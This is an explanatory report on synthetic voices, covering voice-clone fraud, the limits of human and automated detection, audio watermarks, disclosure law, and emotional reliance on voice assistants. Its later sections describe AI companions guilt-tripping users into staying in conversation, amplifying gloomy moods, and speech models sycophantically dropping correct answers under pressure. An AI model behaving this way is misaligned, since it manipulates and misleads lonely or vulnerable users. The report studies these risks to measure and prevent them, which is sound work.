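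Many of these scams don't need a cloned voice. A victim doesn't know what a particular tax official or bank employee sounds like, so any fluent voice will do. An FBI agent quoted by Hassan says fraudsters also use AI to disguise their voices in romance scams. A ready-made voice would be enough there too, if the victim has never heard the person the fraudster claims to be. Consent checks can't prevent scams that use ready-made voices, but they matter when the victim already knows the voice, as with a relative, a boss or a public figure.

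### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. These scams accounted for almost one in three fraud reports. The total includes all impersonation, whether by text message, email, social media or phone, so it is a poor measure of voice cloning.

Part of the increase came from reports of government impostors, which rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of messages demanding payment of overdue road tolls (FTC, 2026). Many of these were text messages and involved no voice, so it would be misleading to treat the total as a measure of cloning.

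The FBI's figures are more relevant but still cover more than voice cloning. The FBI found that victims lost $893 million to AI-related scams of all kinds in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). The FBI also found that losses to government impersonators rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025, but those losses include scams without AI.

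| What the figure covers | Reported losses, 2025 | Limited to cloned voices? |
|---|---|---|
| All impostor scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | No |
| Scams related to AI (FBI) | $893 million | No |
| Government impersonation (FBI) | Almost $798 million | No |

The categories overlap and come from two agencies that collect reports separately, so dividing one total by another wouldn't give the share of fraud that involves AI. People also report only some of their losses, and a victim may not know whether the voice on the phone was a clone, a person doing an impression, or a stranger whose voice was obscured by a bad connection.

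Hassan's letters cite Deloitte's prediction that AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud losses by 2027. The forecast covers all generative AI, including text and images, and gives only an upper estimate.

#### Individual cases

Individual cases give better evidence of cloning, though the quality of that evidence varies. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after hearing what he believed was a client's voice, and police found that fraudsters had cloned it. In 2019, a manager at a British energy company sent more than $240,000 to a foreign account on instructions in what sounded like his boss's voice. Hassan lists both as cases of cloning.

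In 2025, a man from New York received a prison sentence for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives, and one described hearing a son's voice "full of terror". The prison sentence establishes the fraud, but the only evidence of cloning in Hassan's account is what the victims heard. A frightened parent on a poor phone line can mistake a stranger for their child, and fraudsters were posing as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed.

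The imitation of President Joe Biden in January 2024 is much better documented. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote. TRT World reported that a political consultant who worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals admitted being behind it. Because of his admission, investigators didn't have to rely on listeners' impressions to establish that the voice was artificial. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

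A list of blocked voices should stop this kind of cloning, since a sitting president is among the easiest people to include. Two and a half years after the call, the students who tested Speechify uploaded part of a Biden speech, cloned his voice and had it repeat the call's message to New Hampshire's voters.

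## Telling synthetic speech from real

Consent checks won't stop every voice clone, so people also need ways to recognise synthetic speech. They can judge by ear, run detection software on a recording, or check for an audio watermark, an inaudible signal that some companies add to their synthetic speech so that software can recognise it.

A woman who gets a call from her grandson could ask whether the voice sounds like him, or whether it sounds human at all. Listeners answer these two questions quite differently.

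### Judging by ear

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested both questions with voice clones of 220 Americans, made with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service using two recordings per person.

In the identity test, the researchers played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. The median was 83% when one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, and 11% when the clips were real recordings of two different people with similar voices.

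Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% that would be expected from guessing.

The clones were thus better at sounding like a particular person than at sounding human. That still helps a fraudster, because few people who answer the phone wonder whether the caller is human. But the listeners in the identity test didn't know the speakers, so the 83% doesn't measure how often a clone would fool a speaker's family.

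Clones did even better in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). In each of three experiments, 50 British listeners heard single sentences read by 40 real people, by clones of those people, and by generic AI voices that did not copy a particular person. The table shows how often listeners called each kind of voice human.

| Voices in the experiment | Real | Clones | Generic AI |
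|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | not included | 41% |
| Real and clones | 62% | 58% | not included |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

These percentages mix two things: how well listeners can tell voices apart, and how readily they answer "human". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). If $H$ is the share of real voices that listeners call human and $F$ is the share of synthetic voices that they call human, then

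$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that listeners can't tell the voices apart. From the averages in the table, d′ is about 1.1 for the generic voices in the first row and 0.1 for the clones in the second.

Listeners were almost unable to recognise the clones, but the test was unusually hard because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the real ones. Such sounds can help listeners identify a real speaker. In Barrington and colleagues' study, six clips were classified correctly by every listener. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

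The generic voices sounded less human, but listeners rated them slightly more trustworthy than the real voices (58 out of 100 compared with 54) and considerably more dominant.

#### Are people getting worse at it?

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The game included fakes from 138 speech systems and repeated the format of a 2021 study. In 2021, players correctly identified 73% of both real and fake clips. In 2026, they correctly identified 71% of the fakes but only 64% of the real clips.

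Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. But players seem to have become both more suspicious and less able to tell the difference, because greater suspicion alone should have helped them catch more fakes. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. If it had stayed at 1.2 while accuracy on real clips fell to 64%, players would have caught about 80% of the fakes. Some of the drop may be due to harder recordings, since two of the three collections the real clips came from appeared after 2021.

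Practice helped a little. The game revealed the right answer after each clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't make their judgements more accurate.

Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age. But their age analysis stopped at 49, so it provides no evidence about the grandparents whom fraudsters often call.

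### Listening to a conversation

Most of these clips lasted only a few seconds, and a phone call gives the listener more speech to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest that a suspicious listener ask open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. That may not help against a fraudster using live voice conversion, who answers in his own words and with his own hesitations.

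In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations. They recorded 28 volunteers talking with nine spoken assistants, including ones from OpenAI and Google, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They often gave the assistant a human role, such as the volunteer's mother, and told it not to reveal what it was. They then had 397 people listen to these recordings and to conversations between two humans, and judge whether the second speaker in each was human.

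Listeners took the assistants for human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system, and recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. In ratings of the recordings, the assistants did nearly as well as humans on logic and memory. They were recognisable as machines mostly by their delivery, which had a regular rhythm, put weak stress on important words, and lacked "ums" and audible breaths.

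These results are probably out of date for the newest assistants. Li and colleagues finished collecting them in September 2025, ten months before GPT-Live came out. They also evened out the pauses in the recordings and discarded many human conversations with interruptions, because many of the assistants couldn't yet interrupt in the same way. This was fair to the older systems, but it removed most differences in timing, which full-duplex models were designed to improve.

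In October 2026, the payments company Block announced Dessa, a full-duplex model trained entirely on recordings of human conversation, without text. In Block's demonstrations, Dessa laughs mid-sentence, gasps at good news and stumbles when corrected, the kinds of sounds that Li and colleagues found missing. But The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* points out that all the demonstrations came from Block. Only selected safety researchers have access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Why Jack Dorsey’s new voice AI is taking over social feeds*.

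The judges in Li and colleagues' study listened to other people's conversations. In a more realistic test, volunteers would talk on the phone with either a person or an assistant, with the timing left intact, and then say which it was. Some calls should come without a warning that the voice might be artificial.

### Detection software

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on thousands of clips labelled real or synthetic. They don't specify which differences it should use, so it learns to use whichever ones separate the two groups.

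Some of those differences come from how speech models work. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, explain that models trained to minimise their average error tend towards an average voice and lose some of the speaker's individual features. A synthetic voice may also keep a regional accent on common words but lose it on rare ones. Other differences are accidents of the training data. If the synthetic clips all begin with perfect silence and the real ones with a faint hum, the network can learn to detect the silence. It will then fail on a synthetic clip that begins with a hum.

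Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly flags real speech as often as it misses fakes. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

*DetectZoo* (2026) describes the widely used ASVspoof 2019 collection as largely saturated, meaning that detectors have little room left to improve on it. But in *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors on speech from ten newer systems. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or higher. Sharma and Wang didn't retrain the detectors, so the results show how detectors perform on a new generator before their developers have adapted them to it. The hardest system to detect was Seed-VC, a voice conversion tool, on which every detector had an equal error rate of at least 41%.

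#### Compression and noise

A traditional phone line carries almost nothing above 4 kilohertz, and compression discards fine detail that people barely notice. Either can remove the traces of synthesis that a detector relies on, and background noise can mask those that remain.

Sharma and Wang measured some of these effects. For their best detector, the equal error rate was 26.7% on unprocessed clips.

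| Change to the synthetic clips | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| MP3 compression | 48.4% |
| High frequencies removed, as on a phone line | 29.5% |
| Other voices in the background | 25.7% |
| Loud white noise | 17.4% |

White noise unexpectedly made the synthetic clips easier to detect. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. A simpler explanation is that their collection includes processed versions of only the synthetic clips, so every noisy clip was fake. Real speech is also noisy on a bad phone line, so the detector would lose this advantage there. The small effect of removing high frequencies may be misleading for the same reason.

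#### Why other tests give better scores

Detectors did much better in other tests. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time. A vendor's paper, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), cites a leaderboard on which 13 detectors scored above 95% in October 2026.

The gap probably depends mostly on how closely the test resembles the training data. Müller and Choong's detector was trained partly on public data, and their fakes came largely from public collections, so its training data may have included many of the same generators. Even so, its accuracy dropped to about 84% on two families of newer systems. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that a commercial detector's error was below 0.1% on clean older benchmarks but 15% on a Mandarin collection with complex distortions. A single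 accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know which generators and recording conditions the test used.

Live calls are also difficult because most detectors are designed for complete recordings, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). During a call, a detector has to classify the voice from the first few seconds, before a frightened victim agrees to anything. Barrington and colleagues also warn that monitoring private calls would raise serious privacy concerns.

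A bank that already records its calls could more easily run a detector for synthetic speech. If the detector wrongly flagged one real caller in 20, the bank couldn't reasonably refuse to serve every flagged caller, but it could hang up and call the customer back on the number in its records. This would inconvenience honest customers only slightly.

### How an audio watermark works

A detector looks for traces that a speech model leaves by accident. Developers can also add a trace on purpose, called a watermark.

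Digital audio is a list of numbers, perhaps 24,000 for each second of sound. The developer chooses a secret pattern $w$ of +1s and −1s in random order, multiplies it by a small strength $a$, and adds the result to the speech $x$. The published audio is $y_i = x_i + a w_i$. To check a recording later, software multiplies its numbers by the same pattern and averages the $n$ products.

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i = a + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i$$

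The speech has no connection with the secret pattern, so the last term tends towards zero as the recording gets longer. If the speech numbers vary by about $\sigma$ and are independent, the last term is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The watermark therefore stands out from chance by a factor of

$$\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the watermark is a hundredth as strong as the speech. After one second, the detector's score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for unmarked speech, a level unmarked speech would reach by chance about 6% of the time. After ten seconds, the score is 4.9 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance in about one in two million unmarked recordings.

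The developer can make the watermark stronger, but then people may hear it. Halving its strength makes it harder to hear, but the software then needs four times as much audio to detect it as reliably. Noise and compression damage the watermark, so it must be stronger than clean audio would require.

Newer watermarks use two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One makes small changes to the speech, and the other learns to detect them after the developer has distorted the audio. Training the two together rewards changes that are hard to hear but survive the distortion. Many watermarks also carry a short message, such as a code for the company that made the speech. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes the training as a balance between keeping the watermark inaudible, recovering the message and withstanding distortion.

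#### What watermarks survive

Published audio watermarks usually remain detectable after ordinary compression. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that software still detected two of them, AudioSeal and WavMark, in at least 96% of clips after conversion to common compressed formats.

Neural codecs are a bigger problem. These compression systems reduce speech to a compact description and then regenerate the sound from it, so a watermark that isn't part of the description is lost. In one comparison, software detected the AudioSeal watermark in anywhere from 91% of clips to none, depending on the codec, and never detected WavMark. *NeuMark* (2026) and *CRAW* (2026) report similar weaknesses in existing watermarks. In all three comparisons, the researchers were proposing their own watermark and had a reason to choose tests that favored it, but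 their agreement makes the weakness credible. As neural codecs spread, people could also remove a watermark unintentionally by forwarding a voice message.

#### The watermark in GPT-Live

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that supported GPT-Live audio carries SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. This applies to ChatGPT's voice mode and to products other companies build on GPT-Live. The robustness figures above are for other watermarks, so they don't show how robust SynthID is.

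Anyone can upload an audio file to OpenAI's verification tool to check it for a SynthID watermark, and companies can build the same check into their own software. The tool also accepts images, which can carry information about their origin in the file's metadata as well as in a watermark, but for audio OpenAI relies only on SynthID.

If the tool finds the watermark, that is good evidence that the audio came from OpenAI's products. It isn't evidence of fraud, since audio from a dental clinic's legitimate phone assistant would carry the same watermark. According to OpenAI's help page, the result doesn't show who made the audio, why they made it, or whether its content is accurate.

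If OpenAI's tool finds nothing, the speech may still be synthetic. The tool isn't designed to recognise other companies' audio, and it can miss OpenAI's if the clip is short, heavily edited or made before OpenAI introduced the watermark. Suppose the police have recordings of 100 scam calls, all with synthetic voices. If 10 came from OpenAI's products and 8 of those still have a detectable watermark, the tool will find nothing in the other 92. OpenAI says in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that the tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal.

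The tool also can't help someone in the middle of a call, because it needs an uploaded file. Fraudsters can avoid watermarks, as they avoid consent checks, by using another service or an open model. Watermarks are more useful afterwards, for example to a journalist checking a leaked recording or a company tracing abuse of its own product.

### Rules on disclosure

A company can also tell people that a voice is artificial, and European Union law now often requires it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has three requirements that cover synthetic voices, and an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, gave some companies more time to comply with one of them.

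| Duty | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Developers of the system | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it | Developers of the system | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market before August 2 |
| Label deepfakes, such as a convincing imitation of a real person | Organisations that use the system | August 2, 2026 |

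The law firm Goodwin writes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the transparency duties came into force in August. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, the extension to December covers only the marking of older systems' output. GPT-Live came out in July, so OpenAI could presumably have waited until December to add the watermark, but it did so two days before the August date.

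The European Commission published a code of practice for these duties on June 10, 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory.

The exception for obvious cases will be hard to apply to phone calls. Someone who taps the voice button in ChatGPT knows they are talking to an AI, but someone who phones a clinic and hears the receptionist's voice say "mhmm" may not. Li and colleagues' listeners sometimes mistook even 2025 assistants for people. A clinic could avoid relying on the exception by having its assistant introduce itself as an AI at the start of every call.

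The United States has a narrower rule. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on phone calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using such a voice in a robocall. The ruling doesn't apply when a customer phones a company and an AI answers, and it doesn't require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial.

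Fraudsters are unlikely to ask for consent or announce that they are using AI, so rules like these work mainly on companies that can be held responsible, such as phone companies. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the Biden calls, received a $1 million fine, according to Barrington and colleagues.

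## Emotional reliance and manipulation in spoken conversation

Disclosure rules do little about the emotional risks of spoken conversation, because people can still grow attached to a voice after being told that it is artificial. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that some relationship researchers use the term "dual consciousness" for the state of feeling close to a chatbot while knowing that it can't care about you.

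Suppose a widower talks to a voice assistant every evening, and after a few months he looks forward to these conversations more than any other part of his day. He has grown attached, which could happen even if the assistant did nothing wrong. If it tells him "I missed you today", it is encouraging the attachment. If he says good night and the assistant keeps him talking for another half-hour by replying in a hurt voice, "Already? I was enjoying this," it has used emotion to change what he does. This is emotional manipulation, even if nobody at the company planned it.

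To measure attachment to a voice assistant, researchers have to follow users for weeks or months. They can check whether the assistant encourages attachment by examining its individual replies. To show manipulation, they have to compare what users do after an emotional appeal with what they do without one.

### How a voice could strengthen attachment

People become attached to someone who seems safe and reliable. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), this can happen with chatbots when users who don't feel judged and get affirming replies disclose more about themselves, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or an AI. Participants expected more emotional support from a human (by 0.43 standard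 deviations) but also more judgement (by 0.71).

Speech could strengthen this process. A warm tone can make an ordinary sentence sound affectionate. A short silence after a confession can suggest that the assistant is thinking about it, and a laugh at the right moment rewards the user for making a joke.

GPT-Live also says "mhmm" or "got it" while the user is talking. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* summarises experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness mainly by making users feel heard. Listening sounds could produce that feeling even when the model has misunderstood the user.

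Mirroring a user's mood can help or harm them. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 conversations shared by users of AI companions, which found that the companions mirrored and amplified users' emotions. A speech model can do this with its voice as well as its words. If a man talks flatly about losing his job, a quieter voice may comfort him. But if the assistant sounds gloomier as he does, where a friend might suggest a walk, he could end an hour's conversation feeling worse than when he began.

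Developers have a commercial reason to include these features. OpenAI judged GPT-Live partly by how pleasant people found it in conversations of five to ten minutes. Conversations that short can't show whether people come to depend on the voice.

### The four-week trial

The most detailed experiment on voice and attachment took place before full-duplex assistants reached ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

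Each participant got a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode, with written instructions that made the neutral voice professional and emotionally distant and the engaging voice more engaging than usual. Participants in the voice groups could also type.

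The researchers also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some participants got personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others got prompts about practical tasks, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the three conversation types with the three versions of ChatGPT made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early analysis that compared the groups after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot.

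| Outcome | Scale | Starting point | Voice compared with text, adjusted for time | Neutral voice compared with text, among longer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of trial | Lower | No difference reported |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | Start of trial | No difference reported | Lower |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 | Lower | No difference reported |
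| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 | Lower | Higher |

In this analysis, voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage weakened with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. One plausible explanation is that a few minutes of speech might be more comforting than typing, while a long conversation with a distant, professional voice might take up time without comforting the user much.

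However, the revised paper doesn't support a general benefit of voice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that neither the version of ChatGPT nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

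#### How adjusting for time can mislead

The early analysis could have shown a benefit where none existed. The researchers assigned the voices at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and the voice may have influenced that decision.

Suppose half the people in each group score 3 for loneliness and half score 2, and voice doesn't affect these scores. The lonelier people talk twice as long as the others, and everyone talks twice as long by voice as by text.

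| | Minutes a day by text | Minutes a day by voice | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less lonely people | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Lonelier people | 10 | 20 | 3 |

The text and voice groups both have an average loneliness of 2.5. If the researchers compare only people who talked for ten minutes, the text users score 3 and the voice users score 2. Voice then appears to have reduced loneliness by one point, even though it had no effect.

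The real data may not have followed this pattern. But among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the largest group had the engaging voice and no set topic, so voice may well have affected how long people talked. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, so the finding of no significant effect is more trustworthy.

#### What the time spent shows

Phang and colleagues report that people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to socialise less by the end of the trial. The correlation between total time and the change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in time account for roughly 5% of the variation in that change (0.217 squared). The link is modest and could run in either direction. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day may see less of her friends as a result, or she may have started talking to it because her friends moved away.

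People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more. Fang and colleagues' regression controlled for starting levels of socialising, and longer use still predicted less socialising at the end. Existing isolation is therefore less likely to explain the whole link. Something that happened during the month could also have contributed, such as a break-up that led a participant both to stay at home and to talk to ChatGPT more.

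The early analysis also found that people who began with high emotional dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. If this is right, making every assistant sound distant could hurt some of the users the change was meant to protect. But the finding concerns only a subgroup, and the same analysis's main finding about voice no longer held after the revision, so another trial would have to confirm it.

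#### What the trial could have missed

With about 327 people in each of the text, neutral voice and engaging voice groups, a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. A large average effect of voice over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but a severe effect on a few people could easily have gone unnoticed. If one user in 50 got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the group average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations.

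The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and only 39% finished. People who found their assigned voice irritating, or felt that the conversations were becoming unhealthy, may have been more likely to leave. Almost 70% of those who finished had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, but the trial didn't start measuring dependence and problematic use until after the first week. It would have missed an attachment that formed in the first few days and then stayed level.

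The trial's participants also couldn't choose their voice, and some had to talk about topics that may not have interested them. Phang and colleagues expect these restrictions to have reduced emotional use, which is usually voluntary. Advanced Voice Mode spoke only after the user had finished, so the trial couldn't test the effect of an assistant that murmurs while the user is speaking.

#### The missing group

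Every participant used ChatGPT, which limits the trial's conclusions more than any of these details. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

Loneliness might have fallen anyway. People who join a study during an unusually bad week tend to feel better a month later, an effect called regression to the mean. Phang and colleagues found signs of this effect. On each of the four measures, scores tended to fall for participants who started high and rise for those who started low. The season, the $100 payment or repeatedly answering questions about their feelings could also have contributed.

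The same gap affects the comparison between voice and text. If both made users equally dependent, the trial would find no difference between them. The result therefore shows only that voice had no clear average disadvantage compared with typing, not that voice is harmless.

#### Whom people want to talk to

Shi and colleagues reanalysed the trial to see whether participants would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, which the four main measures did not cover. Daily conversations shifted their preference from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Because the researchers had assigned topics at random, a difference between topics is better evidence of cause than the correlation with time.

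This could be an early stage of reliance. A woman who gets into the habit of telling ChatGPT about her arguments with her husband may feel no lonelier after four weeks, but she might stop phoning her sister about them. The effect on her relationship with her sister could take much longer to appear.

Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in text-only experiments, where people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or another person. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. But only people who had originally chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. An assistant could therefore draw people away from human support even if they don't consider its support better.

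### How people use ChatGPT's voice

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They used a language model to search for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or an assistant calling someone "honey". To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of these cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. The researchers found no clear sign that voice conversations had more of these cues in the trial, where they decided who used voice. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A developer that looked only at its usage data could therefore mistake its users' preferences for an effect of the voice.

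Conversations in Standard Voice Mode, the older cascade, had slightly more emotional cues than those in the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode. So an expressive voice isn't necessary for emotional conversation, although Phang and colleagues point out that Advanced Voice Mode was new and people may not have been used to it.

On the platform, these searches used transcripts, so they missed any warmth in the voice itself. In the trial, the assistant's typed messages had more emotional cues than its speech, even when it used the engaging voice. Perhaps the typed replies were longer or more effusive, while the voice expressed warmth through tone.

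#### A small group of heavy users

The researchers built a group of heavy users by repeatedly adding the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode on a given day. They then examined about 6,000 of these users who spoke mostly English. Most of them triggered a typical cue in less than 1% of their conversations. The cues were common among the most emotional tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

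Most users' emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent over time, but a small number of users showed a steady increase. The data don't show why. Talking to the assistant may have caused the increase, or it may have come from events in the users' lives, such as a divorce.

In a survey with 4,076 responses, a minority of users considered ChatGPT a friend, though the share was slightly higher among heavy users. Users who considered it a friend also had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the automated search had some validity. However, the respondents were volunteers, and they saw the survey on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Some of the most attached voice users may therefore never have seen the survey.

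#### Losing a familiar voice

Both heavy and ordinary users said a change to the model's voice or personality would affect them, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. A routine product update can therefore distress users who are attached to the model.

The closure of Soulmate, a companion app, is an extreme case. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites a 2024 study by Banks in which most participants described the closure as a death. Many tried to recreate their companions on other services.

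The planned retirement of ChatGPT's older voice modes could upset some users too. OpenAI has remastered the same nine voices for GPT-Live, so a user may find that a familiar voice sounds slightly different and has different speaking habits. OpenAI could learn a good deal by surveying consenting heavy users before and after the change. It could also let people hear the old and new versions side by side for a while, which would cost little and might make the change less upsetting for some of them.

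### What companion chatbots do for loneliness

Trials with other comparison groups partly fill the gap left by the MIT and OpenAI trial. But they mostly involve typed chat, and none of the results below isolates the effect of a voice.

Some of the evidence in favor of AI companions comes from short experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant. The relief was temporary, and researchers observed it over periods of up to a week.

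A longer text-only trial was less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers assigned new students one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, some texted with another first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

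The students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks later only those who had texted another student were less lonely. In UBC Psychology's version of the article, the researcher Li suggests that Sam's users missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that the students with human partners first met them briefly face to face. It also isn't clear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it would have been a poor substitute for a friend, and a newer chatbot might do better.

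Even so, Sam's results show why a developer should measure mood and loneliness separately. A user can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of the month, so a company that asked only "How do you feel now?" would conclude that its product was helping.

Other results are mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared companion users with a control group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Another study, reported by 404 Media, surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked heavier chatbot use with greater loneliness. That is consistent with the MIT and OpenAI trial, but it doesn't show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use.

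Voice could strengthen either of these effects. If speech makes people feel more heard, a spoken companion may bring more relief than Sam did. For the same reason, its users might be less motivated to find human company.

### Testing for emotional pressure

A companion chatbot can pressure a user while appearing to help. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant in a romantic relationship with a chatbot called Alaric, whose expressions of care may reinforce the participant's reliance on it. Some caring remarks also place a demand on the user. If a chatbot says, "I feel awful when you're this unhappy," as a friend might, its claim to be hurt gives the user a reason to act for its sake.

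The line could be even harder to resist when spoken aloud, because the voice would sound hurt. To find out how much the voice adds, researchers would have to keep the words the same and change only the delivery.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* comes closest to this on a large scale. In five randomised field experiments with 123,946 automated calls, researchers varied the emotional tone and the apparent age and gender of a chatbot's voice, among other things. No voice worked best everywhere, and the effects depended on the user, the task and the setting. A developer therefore can't test one persuasive voice in one situation and assume the results apply to the rest of its product. Some of the changes were to wording, such as making a statement instead of asking a question, so the experiments don't always isolate tone. Businesses also made the calls, which may influence people differently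 from an assistant they have talked to every night for a year.

Researchers have also tested speech models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question. If it is right, the user pushes for a wrong answer, for example by giving critical feedback or asking "Are you sure?" The researchers tested some of these challenges with speech at half, normal and one and a half times normal speed. Overall, models gave in more often when the speech was faster, though in a fair number of cases they gave in less often.

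This matters for emotional safety because a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure may also agree when a user says her friends are all against her. But the test only measures agreement about facts. A model could stick to the correct answer on every geography question and still flatter a lonely user, so developers need a separate test for emotional flattery.

#### An experiment with goodbyes

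A developer could test for emotional manipulation using the widower's "good night". Consenting volunteers would use an assistant for several weeks, knowing that its manner might vary. When they said goodbye, it would give the same reply, "Already? All right, good night," in either a neutral or a disappointed voice. The developer would count how many people were still talking two minutes later.

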